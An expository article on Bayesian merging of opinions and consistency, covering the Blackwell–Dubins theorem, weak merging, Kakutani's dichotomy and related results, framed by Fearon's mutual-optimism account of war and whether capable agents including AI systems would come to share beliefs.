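# Merging of opinions and Bayesian consistency: would capable agents come to share beliefs?

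## The argument that capable agents would come to agree

Merging of opinions occurs when learners who start from different beliefs see the same evidence and their forecasts converge. Results in probability theory show that this happens under certain conditions on the starting beliefs and the evidence. Bayesian consistency is a related property of a single learner, whose beliefs converge on the truth. Both concern Bayesian agents, which assign a probability to every event in question and revise it by Bayes' rule when they observe something. Statisticians and philosophers have used the results to defend science against the charge that it rests on personal opinion. The results also suggest an argument that very capable agents, including AI systems, would not hold conflicting beliefs for long, so a misjudgment of the odds would not lead them to war.

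### How differing estimates can rule out a settlement

Two agents, A and B, want the same 100 dollars. They can agree on a split, or each can pay 20 dollars to fight for the whole sum. If both put A's chance of winning at one half, a fight is worth 30 dollars to each (half of 100, less 20), and both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 30. If each is instead sure it will win, both value a fight at 80 dollars, and no split of 100 dollars can give both that much. This second situation is usually called mutual optimism. The example comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), in which the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when fighting destroys part of what they want.

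Fearon's model also gives the size of disagreement that matters. Measure everything as a share of the prize. A expects to win with probability p and would pay c_A to fight; B expects to win with probability r and would pay c_B. If neither has a taste for or against risk, A accepts nothing below p − c_A and B nothing below r − c_B, so a split that both prefer to war exists exactly when

p + r − 1 < c_A + c_B.

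The left side is the gap between A's and B's probabilities that A wins. To avoid this war, they need that gap to be smaller than the combined cost of fighting, which is 0.4 in the example, so their beliefs don't have to be identical.

Fearon's historical example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders thought their victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side even odds if it attacked at once. The two estimated chances of winning add up to well over 1. According to Fearon, historians consider this disagreement a major cause of the war.

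Fearon follows the economist John Harsanyi, who held that rational agents with the same information should have the same beliefs. On that view, two rational sides can reach conflicting estimates only if they have private information, and Japan did know things about its army that Russia did not. But private information doesn't explain why the estimates stay in conflict, since both sides could gain by sharing what they know. Fearon adds that states also have incentives to misrepresent their information. A state may bluff to get better terms, or hide its war plans because they are more useful when secret. He attributes disagreement between analysts who have the same facts to bounded rationality, which falls outside the strictly rational account.

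Harsanyi's principle amounts to the strong assumption that all rational agents have the same starting probabilities, which many Bayesians see no reason to accept. If two flawless reasoners may start with different probabilities, they may also disagree after seeing the same evidence. Merging offers a way to get something close to Harsanyi's conclusion without his assumption. The agents can start with different probabilities, within limits, and evidence brings their beliefs closer together.

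### The premises

Written out, the argument that ideally rational agents would not fight from mutual optimism has five premises.

1. Each agent updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule.
2. Both agents receive the same growing body of evidence, and that evidence bears on the disputed question.
3. Neither agent's starting beliefs exclude anything that the other's allow.
4. The truth is among the hypotheses that the agents entertain.
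5. Enough evidence arrives before the agents must act.

If all five premises hold, then by the time A and B must choose between fighting and settling, their estimates of who would win are close, and there is a split that both prefer to war. The agents need premises 1 to 3 for their opinions to merge, and premise 4 as well for those opinions to reach the truth. Premise 5 lets them act on shared beliefs, because a theorem about the limit doesn't establish how soon their beliefs will be close.

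### A coin that decides a war

Suppose a coin lands heads either three quarters or one quarter of the time, and that A will win the war if it favours heads and B will win if it favours tails. Before any toss, A gives a probability of 0.9 that the coin favours heads, and B gives 0.5. These are their *priors*. Both watch the same tosses and revise by *conditioning*, which means replacing their probability for an event with their probability for that event given what they have seen. The new probability is called a *posterior*. A head is three times as probable if the coin favours heads as it is if the coin favours tails, so each head multiplies an agent's odds that the coin favours heads by 3, and each tail divides them by 3.

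Mathematicians compare whole bodies of belief, rather than single estimates, using the *total variation distance*, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two measures give to the same event. It runs from 0 (complete agreement) to 1. Let P be A's probability measure over infinite sequences of tosses and Q be B's. After A and B have both seen the same n tosses, d_n is the total variation distance between their forecasts of all later tosses. Merging means that d_n goes to 0 as n grows.

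In this example d_n equals the gap between the two agents' posteriors for "the coin favours heads". The agents disagree most about whether three quarters of all future tosses will land heads in the long run, which has probability 1 if the coin favours heads and 0 if it is the other coin. Their forecasts of the next toss alone are closer together. At the start, A expects heads with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.5.

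| Tosses seen | A: coin favours heads | B: coin favours heads | d_n | Least A accepts of 100 dollars | Least B accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 70 | 30 |
| 1 tail | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 55 | 55 |
| 7 heads, 3 tails | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.011 | 80 | 0 |
| 15 heads, 5 tails | 0.999998 | 0.999983 | 0.000015 | 80 | 0 |

Before the first toss, the agents are close to war, since only a 70 to 30 split leaves both indifferent between settling and fighting. If the first toss lands tails, both see it and update correctly, but their beliefs move further apart and no settlement is acceptable to both. After ten tosses, the danger has gone. If A and B had to decide after that first tail, they would fight, even though they were on their way to agreement. Premise 5 covers this case.

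Both P and Q give probability 1 to the event that d_n goes to 0. Under P, the coin favours either heads or tails, so by the law of large numbers the lead of heads over tails grows without bound in one direction or the other. Both agents' odds then go to infinity together or to zero together. The same reasoning applies under Q. An event that has probability 1 under a measure happens *almost surely*, and the phrase means little until one names the measure. Heads and tails could still alternate forever, in which case the agents would never settle, but P and Q both give that sequence probability 0.

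Suppose now that the coin is in fact fair, a possibility that neither agent considered. With probability 1, the numbers of heads and tails will then be equal again and again. Each time, A and B return to their starting probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, so their opinions never merge, though both agents were certain they would. Even agreement between the agents therefore depends on the truth. Premises 1 to 3 imply that the agents themselves assign probability 1 to merging, but something like premise 4 is needed to conclude that merging has probability 1 under the true distribution.

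Premise 3 fails if B starts out certain that the coin favours tails. No run of heads can raise a probability of 0, so if the coin favours heads, A becomes more and more certain of it while B's belief stays the same, and d_n approaches 1.

The second of Premise 2's two parts is easy to overlook. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, by the philosophers Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, gives an example. One agent assigns an event G probability 0.1 and another assigns it 0.9. Both watch the toss of a fair coin unrelated to G. However many such tosses they share, they learn nothing about G. The toss can even make them disagree on a question where they had agreed. Before it, both assign probability 0.5 to the event that G and heads either both occur or both fail to occur. After they see heads, the first agent assigns that event 0.1 and the second assigns it 0.9.

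### What agreement can mean

Two agents can agree and both be wrong. If A and B had each started out certain that the coin favours tails, d_n would be 0 after every toss, whatever the coin's actual bias. Merging concerns the distance between the agents, while consistency concerns the distance between one agent and the truth, and a result about either does not automatically establish the other.

Agents can also come to agree by exchanging opinions, without new evidence about the world. The simplest method is to pool their opinions. A and B might average their 0.9 and 0.5 and both adopt 0.7. They would then agree, but their agreement would not be evidence that 0.7 is right. *Opinion Pooling*, a volume in the Cambridge Elements series, surveys pooling rules. A subtler method is for each agent to treat the other's opinion as a clue to what the other knows. The best-known result of this kind is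 Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that agents with a common prior cannot knowingly go on holding different estimates.

Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, applied this reasoning to Fearon's problem. In their example, Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. They can then bet on who rolled higher, at a small cost to each, but only if both accept. If Alice considered only her own roll, she would accept with a 4, 5 or 6. But Bob would reason the same way, so she can infer from his acceptance that he rolled at least a 4, and her own 4 can at best tie. Once both refuse to bet on a 4, a 5 becomes a bad bet for the same reason. Only the 6s remain, and since two 6s would tie and both players would still pay the cost, neither bets. Likewise, if war requires the consent of both sides, two states that each have good private news about their armies should treat the other's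 willingness to fight as bad news.

This argument against mutual optimism does not rely on merging. It applies even on the eve of battle, without a long run of data, but in its basic form it requires a common prior. The merging argument allows different priors and instead requires a great deal of shared evidence.

### Who has argued this way

The argument is an old one about human inquirers. It was meant to defend a theory of probability and had nothing to do with war. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, called his own school of subjective Bayesians "personalistic". They take a probability to measure somebody's opinion. *Bayesian statistical inference for psychological research* (Edwards, Lindman and Savage, 1963) specifies that this is the opinion of an ideally consistent person. Many different opinions can be consistent, so the obvious complaint is that two scientists could draw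 opposite conclusions from the same experiment without either being at fault.

The standard reply is that opinions merge. Personal differences at the start do no lasting harm, because shared data gradually removes them. In a line that Nielsen and Stewart quote, Edwards and his co-authors offered the approximate merging of divergent opinions as "one reason why empirical research is called 'objective'". Savage told fellow statisticians in a lecture that part of the subject of inference is to explain how people so often reach "practically identical opinions in the light of evidence". The main mathematical support is a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarized it as "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data". "Not too opinionated"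 is premise 3, and "enough common data" combines premises 2 and 5.

Nielsen and Stewart think that much activism, argument and mediation seems to rest on a much looser belief, that rational agents who learn the same evidence resolve their disagreements. Their example of an election shows that this is false for finite evidence. One polling expert gives the first of two parties a 5/12 chance of winning, and another gives it 7/12. Both then learn who won each party's primary. The first expert thinks that the first party has picked its weaker candidate and lowers the estimate to 1/3, while the second thinks that it has picked its stronger one and raises the estimate to 2/3. They now disagree more than before, though neither has made a mistake. This need not trouble a defender of subjective probability, because scientists can wait for more data. The argument about war can't rely on waiting, and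 to that extent it requires more from the theorems than Savage and his colleagues did.

The nearest discussions of AI systems base their hopes and fears on arguments other than merging. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) is a sequence of essays about artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems with broadly human or greater abilities. In one of the essays, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton builds on Fearon and traces damaging conflict between rational agents to three main sources: private information that an agent has reason not to disclose, inability to commit to a settlement, and failure to coordinate. The essay's case for optimism is that AGIs might be far better than states at disclosure and commitment. For instance, they could let rivals inspect copies of them, or jointly build a successor bound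 to honour a treaty. This case does not rely on merging, and the list of causes has no separate entry for agents that share all their information and still assign different probabilities.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, does discuss such disagreement, between AI systems and people. He expects it to be unusually severe because there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, AI capabilities are hard to measure, and the two sides may use quite different tools to turn data into predictions. One of his remedies is to design AI systems that analyse information in ways similar to ours. Neither Clifton and colleagues nor Goldstein makes the five-premise argument for AI, and Goldstein's worry counts against it.

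Differences in how agents interpret data do not refute the argument, though. A Bayesian's prior already includes how the agent would interpret each possible observation, so two agents that interpret the same data very differently can still merge. They fail to merge when they differ so much that one gives probability 0 to something the other thinks possible, or when at least one is not updating by Bayes' rule.

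## Merging of opinions and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem

Blackwell and Dubins's 1962 theorem makes premise 3 of the argument precise. It also specifies under whose probabilities the agreement is certain, which short summaries often omit.

### The theorem

P, Q and d_n keep their meanings from the coin example, but the shared observations x₁, x₂, … can now be of any kind. In symbols,

d_n = sup |P(A | x₁…x_n) − Q(A | x₁…x_n)|,

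where "sup" stands for the largest gap over all events A. These include events that no finite number of observations can settle, such as "heads comes up infinitely often". Q is *absolutely continuous* with respect to P, written Q ≪ P, if Q gives probability 0 to every event to which P gives probability 0. The theorem is then short:

If Q ≪ P, then d_n → 0 with Q-probability 1.

The condition and the conclusion each apply in only one direction. An example in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from a teaching project in quantitative economics, shows why the direction matters. A coin lands heads with unknown probability p. The agent with measure P considers all values of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. The agent with measure Q considers only values below 1/2 possible, and all of those equally likely. Here Q ≪ P, because P gives every event at least half the probability that Q gives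 it. The reverse fails, because a long-run frequency of heads above 1/2 has probability 1/2 under P and 0 under Q.

In this case d_n is the P-agent's current probability that p exceeds 1/2. It goes to 0 if p is below 1/2, so the agents merge, and to 1 if p is above 1/2, so they end up as far apart as possible. The Q-agent is therefore certain that they will merge, while the P-agent gives merging a probability of 1/2. For both to be certain, P must also be absolutely continuous with respect to Q, and the theorem then applies in both directions.

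Q can also be the process that generates the data, rather than an agent's opinion. The theorem then gives a condition under which an agent with measure P will eventually forecast accurately.

### Why it is true

The proof follows QuantEcon's version and tracks the *likelihood ratio* Z_n, which is the probability of the observations so far under Q divided by their probability under P. In the earlier coin example, A (with measure P) starts at 0.9 for "favours heads" and B (with measure Q) starts at 0.5. A expects a first toss of tails with probability 0.3, and B expects it with probability 0.5. Z_1 is therefore 0.5/0.3, or 5/3, after a tail and 0.5/0.7, or 5/7, after a head.

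Before the toss, A's expected value for Z_1 is 0.7 × 5/7 + 0.3 × 5/3 = 1, the same as Z_0. Under P, the expected value of the next likelihood ratio always equals the current ratio, because P's probability for each outcome cancels against the same probability in the denominator, leaving Q's probabilities, which sum to 1. A sequence with this property is a *martingale*.

Because Q ≪ P, the Radon–Nikodym theorem also gives a likelihood ratio for the entire infinite sequence, a non-negative quantity Z_∞. For any event A, Q(A) is the average under P of Z_∞, with Z_∞ replaced by 0 on sequences where A does not occur. In the example, Z_∞ is 5/9 if the coin favours heads and 5 if it favours tails. If E_n is the expected value under P given the first n observations, then Z_n = E_n[Z_∞], so the current ratio is the P-agent's best estimate of the final one. The whole sequence determines Z_∞, so a theorem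 of Paul Lévy implies that Z_n → Z_∞ with P-probability 1.

The next step is to express d_n through these ratios. After n observations, the factor that converts P's forecast of the future into Q's is Z_∞/Z_n, and its expected value under P's forecast is 1. Q's forecast exceeds P's by the most on the event that this factor is greater than 1. Since the factor averages 1, its total excess above 1 equals its total shortfall below 1, and each is half of the average distance from 1. Therefore

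d_n = E_n|Z_∞ − Z_n| / (2Z_n).

After one tail, A's probability that the coin favours heads is 0.75. The numerator is 0.75 × |5/9 − 5/3| + 0.25 × |5 − 5/3| = 5/3 and the denominator is 10/3, so d_1 = 0.5, as in the earlier table.

Showing that d_n tends to 0 requires ruling out a denominator that shrinks to 0. Q's probability that Z_∞ = 0 is the integral of Z_∞ under P over the sequences where Z_∞ is 0, which is 0. The same calculation shows that Q's probability that Z_n = 0 is also 0. So with Q-probability 1 the denominator is never 0 and has a positive limit. Under P, it may shrink to 0. In the example where Q excludes every p above 1/2, Z_∞ is 2 when p is below 1/2 and 0 when p is above it. The agents' opinions never merge on the sequences where Z_∞ is 0.

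The numerator needs more care. Z_n does approach Z_∞, but the numerator is an average over all the futures that the P-agent still considers possible, and a small chance of an enormous Z_∞ could keep that average large. The remedy is to cap it. For any whole number M, let U be Z_∞ capped at M and let V be the excess over M, with U_n and V_n as their expected values after n observations. Then

E_n|Z_∞ − Z_n| ≤ E_n|U − U_n| + 2V_n.

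For the capped part, let W_m be the largest gap between U and U_k for any k from m onwards. When n is at least m, E_n|U − U_n| is at most E_n[W_m], which converges to W_m as n grows, by Lévy's theorem. Since U_k converges to U, W_m goes to 0 as m grows, so the capped part vanishes. V_n converges to V, so the limit superior of the numerator is at most 2V. This bound holds for every M, and because Z_∞ is finite, we can choose an M above it, which makes the excess V equal to 0. The numerator therefore goes to 0 with P-probability 1, and also with Q-probability 1 because Q ≪ P, which completes the proof.

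The distance d_n need not fall at every step, or even fall on average. QuantEcon gives an example with five possible states. P gives each state probability 0.2, and Q gives them 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The first observation reveals whether the state is among the first two or the last three, and the second reveals the state itself. The distance starts at 0.2. After the first observation, its expected value is 0.233 under Q and 0.3 under P, so both agents expect to move further apart before they agree.

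### A sceptic and an optimist

The coin in the previous section had only two possible biases. Suppose instead that p can be anything between 0 and 1. The *Beta* family of priors is convenient here. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to p^(a−1)(1−p)^(b−1), and after k heads in n tosses Bayes' rule updates it to Beta(a + k, b + n − k). The agent's probability of heads on the next toss is then (a + k)/(a + b + n).

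QuantEcon's sceptic and optimist start from Beta(1, 8) and Beta(8, 1) priors, so they expect heads with probability 1/9 and 8/9 respectively. They disagree almost completely (d_0 = 0.99), because the sceptic is almost sure that p is below 1/2 and the optimist is almost sure that it is above. But both densities are positive everywhere between 0 and 1, so neither agent rules out anything the other allows, and each measure is absolutely continuous with respect to the other.

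The lecture simulates 600 tosses of a coin with p = 0.65, of which about 64 per cent land heads. By the end, the sceptic's probability of heads on the next toss is 0.635 and the optimist's is 0.647. These forecasts are nearly the same, but the total variation distance d_600 is still 0.23 because it also covers disagreement about the long run. The sceptic gives a probability a little under 0.4 that the long-run frequency of heads will exceed 0.641, while the optimist gives one a little over 0.6.

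So two agents' beliefs can both narrow around the same value without merging. To merge, their beliefs about p must also be close relative to their width. Here the centres of the two posteriors are 7/(n + 9) apart, a gap that shrinks like 1/n, while the width of each posterior shrinks only like 1/√n. The gap therefore becomes negligible relative to the width, and d_n goes to 0.

However, the agents never come to agree about the past. The likelihood ratio Z_n tends to a positive number, ((1 − p)/p)⁷, so the data never decisively show which agent had the better prior. The observed sequence of 600 tosses was about 59 times as probable under the optimist's prior as under the sceptic's. The agents can still merge, because merging concerns only their forecasts of future tosses.

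### Why the theorem does not cover that coin

The theorem doesn't apply to the simulation, though the simulation looks like an illustration of it. With p fixed at 0.65, the long-run frequency of heads is 0.65 with probability 1. Each agent spreads its belief smoothly over all values of p, so it assigns probability 0 to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65. The simulated path therefore belongs to a set of sequences to which both agents assign probability 0, and a result that holds "almost surely" under P or Q guarantees nothing about the sequences in such a set.

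The theorem does establish that the agents' opinions merge if p is first drawn from one agent's prior and the coin with that p is then tossed. So their opinions merge for every value of p outside some set to which the priors give probability 0. The theorem doesn't identify this set, and any single value, including 0.65, could be in it.

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem closes the gap for this coin. When the tosses come from a coin with a fixed p strictly between 0 and 1, each agent's posterior approaches, in total variation, a normal distribution centred on the observed frequency of heads with variance p(1 − p)/n. That distribution doesn't depend on the prior, so the sceptic's and the optimist's posteriors approach each other. But this theorem relies on a smooth model with a fixed, finite number of unknown quantities, here just one. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't need this assumption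 and covers far more kinds of belief, but its guarantee holds only according to the agents' own beliefs.

Vovk (2023), in *Convergence of opinions*, avoided assuming absolute continuity by replacing probabilities with bets. His motivating case is a pair of forecasters who agree except about two events. One forecaster gives the first event a probability of one in a million and the second a probability of 0, and the other forecaster does the reverse. Their disagreement is tiny, but neither measure is absolutely continuous with respect to the other, so the 1962 Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't apply.

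In Vovk's version, both forecasters repeatedly announce probabilities for the infinite future. A gambler starts with one unit of capital against each forecaster and bets at the odds they quote. Whenever the forecasts are far enough apart, the gambler bets against each forecaster in favour of a compromise between them. Each time, this multiplies the geometric mean of the gambler's two capitals by at least a fixed factor greater than 1. So on every sequence of observations, either the forecasts converge in total variation or the gambler can win unlimited sums from at least one forecaster.

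This applies even when A and B watch tosses of a fair coin and neither had thought the coin could be fair. Their opinions never merge, so at least one of them would lose without limit to a clever enough gambler. These losses penalize lasting disagreement, but they don't make the loser change its mind. Vovk also considers it a big disadvantage that his result, like the original, is purely asymptotic.

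### Agreement about the next toss

Most decisions don't require a forecast of the infinite future. Kalai and Lehrer (1994), in *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions*, introduced a less demanding standard, *weak merging*, for the study of repeated games. Noguchi (2015) explains in *Merging with a set of probability measures* that players who discount future payoffs don't need information about the infinitely distant future. P weakly merges with Q if, for every fixed k, the largest gap between their probabilities for events in the next k observations goes to 0 with Q-probability 1. When each observation has finitely many possible outcomes, checking k = 1 is enough, because a forecast of several steps is a product of one-step forecasts.

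The coin with p = 0.65 shows the difference between the two standards. Each agent's probability of heads on the next toss converges to 0.65, so each weakly merges with the truth. But neither merges with it, because the event "the long-run frequency of heads is exactly 0.65" has true probability 1, and both agents give it probability 0 however many tosses they see. The sceptic's and the optimist's forecasts of the infinite future therefore converge to each other but stay at the maximum total variation distance from the truth.

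| | Before any toss | After 600 tosses | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic's probability of heads next | 0.111 | 0.635 | 0.65 |
| Optimist's probability of heads next | 0.889 | 0.647 | 0.65 |
| d_n between the two agents | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Distance of either agent from the truth about the infinite future | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two agents can also merge weakly without merging fully. In another of QuantEcon's examples, one agent believes that all observations come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, while the other believes that the m-th observation has mean 2/√m and the same variance. After 100 observations, their forecasts of the next observation are only about 0.08 apart in total variation, and this gap goes to 0. But the remaining differences are together enough to distinguish the two hypotheses with certainty, so d_n is 1 at every stage. If the second agent's means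 were 2/m, the remaining differences would together provide very little evidence, and the agents would merge fully.

Fearon's bargaining problem requires only the weaker kind of agreement, provided the war would end within a bounded time. A and B then need to assign similar probabilities to a result that both will see after a limited number of observations. They can still reach a settlement even if they disagree forever about infinite sequences.

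Weak merging is also much easier to achieve. Noguchi showed that a single prior can weakly merge with every process in which the observations are independent and follow one fixed distribution. The same is true of all processes in which the next outcome depends only on some fixed number of previous ones. A prior can fully merge with a coin's tosses only if it puts positive probability on the coin's exact bias, and no prior can do that for more than countably many biases.

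Noguchi also showed that a single prior can weakly merge with every process in a given set if and only if some countable list of conditioning rules eventually captures, to any desired accuracy, how each process depends on its past. A conditioning rule is any way of sorting past histories into finitely many classes, such as by their last two outcomes. No prior weakly merges with every process. For any prior, one can construct a sequence in which each outcome is the one to which the prior gave the lower probability, and the prior's forecasts never become accurate on that sequence.

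Weak merging still requires the agents to have something in common. According to *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (1997), two priors drawn at random, under a very permissive definition of "random", have no chance of coming to agree even about the next observation. The sceptic and the optimist disagree about the coin's bias, but they have far more in common than a random pair because both are certain from the start that the tosses are independent and that the bias never changes.

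### Countable additivity

The proof also assumes *countable additivity*, which means that the probability that one of infinitely many mutually exclusive events E₁, E₂, … occurs is the sum of their probabilities. *Finite additivity* requires this only for finite collections. Most of probability theory assumes countable additivity, but the axioms from which Savage derived subjective probability yield only finite additivity. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, showed that in Savage's framework, without requiring countable additivity, agents with compatible opinions can disagree forever about the same data.

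Their counterexample involves a coin that lands 0 or 1 and whose behavior may change at any time. Suppose Q is the opinion that the coin is fair and always will be. P gives probability 1/2 to the same hypothesis and 1/2 to the hypothesis that at some date the coin will start to land 0 every time. P gives probability 0 to each particular date for the change. Countable additivity would then make the total probability of the dates 0, but finite additivity alone allows it to be 1, given that the change happens.

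P gives every event at least half the probability that Q gives it, so Q ≪ P. Suppose both agents watch t tosses of the coin. The P-agent was already certain that any change would come after toss t, so the tosses are no evidence about whether it will come. Before the first toss and after every toss, Q gives probability 1 to the event that 1 appears infinitely often, while P gives it 1/2, so the distance between the two agents' beliefs stays at 1/2.

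The proof fails where it uses Lévy's theorem. P and Q give the same probability to every finite run of tosses, so Z_n is always 1. The final ratio Z_∞ is 2 if 1 appears infinitely often and 0 otherwise, so Z_n does not converge to it. An ordinary prior over dates, such as 1/2 for the first, 1/4 for the second and so on, would restore convergence. If the coin is fair, each new 1 rules out every earlier date for the change, and the prior gives less and less total probability to the dates that remain.

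Countable additivity is sufficient for merging but not necessary. Pomatto and colleagues say that an opinion has the "Blackwell–Dubins property" if it merges with every opinion that is absolutely continuous with respect to it. (They require only that a large distance between the two opinions become ever less probable, which is slightly weaker than convergence with probability 1.) When each observation is 0 or 1, an opinion has the property exactly when it is not a mixture of two different measures that assign the same probability to every finite run of data. The opinion about the changing coin is such a mixture, and no data can favour one component over the other. But infinitely many opinions that lack countable additivity do have the property.

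The Blackwell–Dubins property also matters for detecting false experts. Pomatto and colleagues imagine a self-declared expert who announces an opinion, and a tester who wants a test that honest, informed experts will almost certainly pass. If the expert may announce any opinion that Savage's axioms allow, then for any such test, someone who knows nothing has a way of choosing an announcement at random that will pass with high probability, whatever the data. But at least one such test can't be passed this way if the expert may announce only opinions with the Blackwell–Dubins property.

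Savage's axioms alone therefore do not guarantee the convergence that he and his colleagues cited in defence of subjective probability. But in the example of the changing coin, the two agents agree completely about every event that finitely many tosses can settle. Pomatto and colleagues' proof implies that if Q ≪ P and each observation has finitely many possible outcomes, the agents' probabilities for all events that finitely many observations can settle converge, even without countable additivity. The agents can still disagree about the infinite future, but no bet on that would ever pay out.

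## Absolute continuity and whether rationality requires it

Premise 3 requires that neither agent's starting beliefs rule out anything that the other's allow. When there are only finitely many possibilities, this means little more than that neither agent can be dogmatic. With infinite sequences of observations, the requirement is much stronger, because two agents can each allow for every observation they might ever make and their beliefs may still never merge.

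### Open-mindedness about data is not enough

In an example from QuantEcon, one agent is certain that a coin lands heads with probability 0.30, and another is certain that the probability is 0.75. Neither rules out any finite run of tosses. But the first agent gives probability 1 to a long-run frequency of 0.30, and the second gives that event probability 0, so their probability measures are *mutually singular*. Conditioning never changes a probability of 0 or 1, so d_n is 1 before the first toss and stays 1 after every toss.

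Their forecasts of the next toss also stay 0.45 apart. Suppose the next toss decides the war from the first section, and the agent who is certain of 0.75 wins on heads. The two sides' combined losses from fighting were 0.4 of the prize. Since the gap between their forecasts is larger than that, no split is acceptable to both, however many tosses they have watched together.

These agents do satisfy a weaker condition, *local absolute continuity*, which is absolute continuity restricted to events that finitely many observations can settle. Any two agents who give positive probability to every finite sequence of tosses satisfy it in both directions. Premise 3 requires the full condition, which also covers events such as "the long-run frequency of heads is 0.30".

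### Kakutani's dichotomy

The two agents in this example never learn anything, so their lasting disagreement may seem unsurprising. But agents can also fail to merge when their forecasts of the next observation grow ever closer, as in an example from the previous section. A theorem that Shizuo Kakutani published in 1948 identifies when this happens for *product measures*, which describe agents who regard the observations as independent. Such an agent may assign each observation a different distribution, but doesn't use past observations to forecast later ones.

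The theorem compares the agents one observation at a time, using the *Hellinger affinity* ρ_m between their probability distributions for the m-th observation. This is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the square root of the product of the two agents' probabilities. (For continuous outcomes, an integral over densities replaces the sum.) The affinity is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no outcome in common. For the two coins it is √(0.30 × 0.75) + √(0.70 × 0.25), or about 0.893.

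Suppose that, for each observation, both agents agree on which outcomes have probability 0. Kakutani's theorem then leaves only two cases:

- If the sum of all the terms 1 − ρ_m is finite, P and Q are absolutely continuous with respect to each other, and the agents merge.
- If that sum is infinite, P and Q are mutually singular, and d_n is 1 at every stage.

The proof uses the likelihood ratio Z_n from the previous section. Under P, the expected value of √Z_n is the product ρ₁ρ₂…ρ_n. In the infinite case this product goes to 0, so Z_n also goes to 0 with P-probability 1, and its limit cannot convert P into Q. In the finite case the product stays above some positive number, and the ratios converge strongly enough that their limit, Z_∞, converts P into Q. The same argument with the agents exchanged shows that Q can be converted into P.

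That example, with normal distributions, shows how small a difference can separate the cases. If μ_m is the mean that the second agent expects for the m-th observation, where the first expects 0, then ρ_m = exp(−μ_m²/8), so the outcome depends on whether the sum of the squared means is finite. For means of 2/m the sum is about 6.6, so those agents merge. For means of 2/√m the squares are 4, 4/2, 4/3 and so on, and their sum is infinite.

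QuantEcon also derives the exact distance, d_n = 2Φ(σ_n/2) − 1, where σ_n² is the sum of the squared means of the observations after the nth and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Second agent's mean for observation m | Gap on the next observation, at the start | Same gap after 100 observations | d_n at the start | d_n after 100 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1 | 1 |
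| 2/√m | 0.68 | 0.079 | 1 | 1 |
| 2/m | 0.68 | 0.008 | 0.80 | 0.080 |

After 100 observations, the agents in the second row disagree about the next observation only about as much as the agents in the third row disagree about the whole future, but d_n never falls in the second row.

Whether these agents merge depends only on how their beliefs about observation m behave as m goes to infinity, so changing any finite number of the means would not alter the outcome.

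### The Consensus-or-Polarization Law

Agents who do learn from the past can fall between Kakutani's two cases. Nielsen and Stewart proved a result for them that they call the Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law. It uses a standard theorem of Lebesgue, by which any Q can be written as

Q = δQ_a + (1 − δ)Q_s,

where δ is between 0 and 1, Q_a is absolutely continuous with respect to P, and Q_s and P are mutually singular. Nielsen and Stewart call δ the degree to which Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P. At δ = 1, Q ≪ P, and at δ = 0 the two measures are mutually singular.

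The law assumes local absolute continuity, so that the P-agent can condition on anything the Q-agent thinks it might observe. It also assumes that the shared evidence would eventually settle every event. Under these assumptions, d_n goes to 0 with Q-probability δ and to 1 with Q-probability 1 − δ.

To see why, let S be an event that has probability 1 under Q_s and 0 under both P and Q_a. The P-agent's probability for S stays at 0 whatever it observes. Lévy's theorem implies that the Q-agent is certain its own probability for S will go to 1 if S is true and to 0 if S is false. If S is true, the agents end up in total disagreement about S, and d_n goes to 1. If S is false, which the Q-agent initially gives probability δ, its forecasts approach those of Q_a, which merge with P's by the Blackwell–Dubins theorem.

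The Q-agent gives probability zero to any middle outcome, such as the distance settling at 0.6 or oscillating forever.

The law also yields a converse to the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. If the Q-agent is certain of merging, δ must be 1, so Q must be absolutely continuous with respect to P. Kalai and Lehrer first proved this in 1994, and Nielsen and Stewart extended it to more general kinds of evidence. Premise 3 is therefore necessary for the agents to be certain of full merging.

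### A coin that might be exactly fair

Suppose the P-agent considers all biases of a coin between 0 and 1 equally likely. The Q-agent gives probability 0.7 to that view and 0.3 to the hypothesis that the coin is exactly fair. Under P, a long-run frequency of exactly 1/2 has probability 0, so Q_a is P, Q_s is the fair coin, and δ = 0.7. The Q-agent therefore gives merging a probability of 0.7. The P-agent is certain of it, because Q gives every event at least 0.7 times its probability under P, which makes P absolutely continuous with respect to Q.

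In this example d_n equals the Q-agent's current probability that the coin is exactly fair. A fair coin gives k heads in n tosses with probability C(n, k)/2ⁿ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k tosses land heads. The P-agent considers every number of heads from 0 to n equally likely, so it gives k heads a probability of 1/(n + 1). By Bayes' rule, the Q-agent's odds that the coin is exactly fair are

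(3/7) × (n + 1) × C(n, k)/2ⁿ.

The middle rows of the table show typical results for a fair coin, each about one standard deviation above an even split. The last row shows a typical result for a coin with a bias of 0.6.

| Tosses seen | d_n | P-agent: heads next | Q-agent: heads next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 55 heads in 100 | 0.68 | 0.549 | 0.516 |
| 516 heads in 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.516 | 0.502 |
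| 5,050 heads in 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.505 | 0.500 |
| 600 heads in 1,000 | 0.00000002 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

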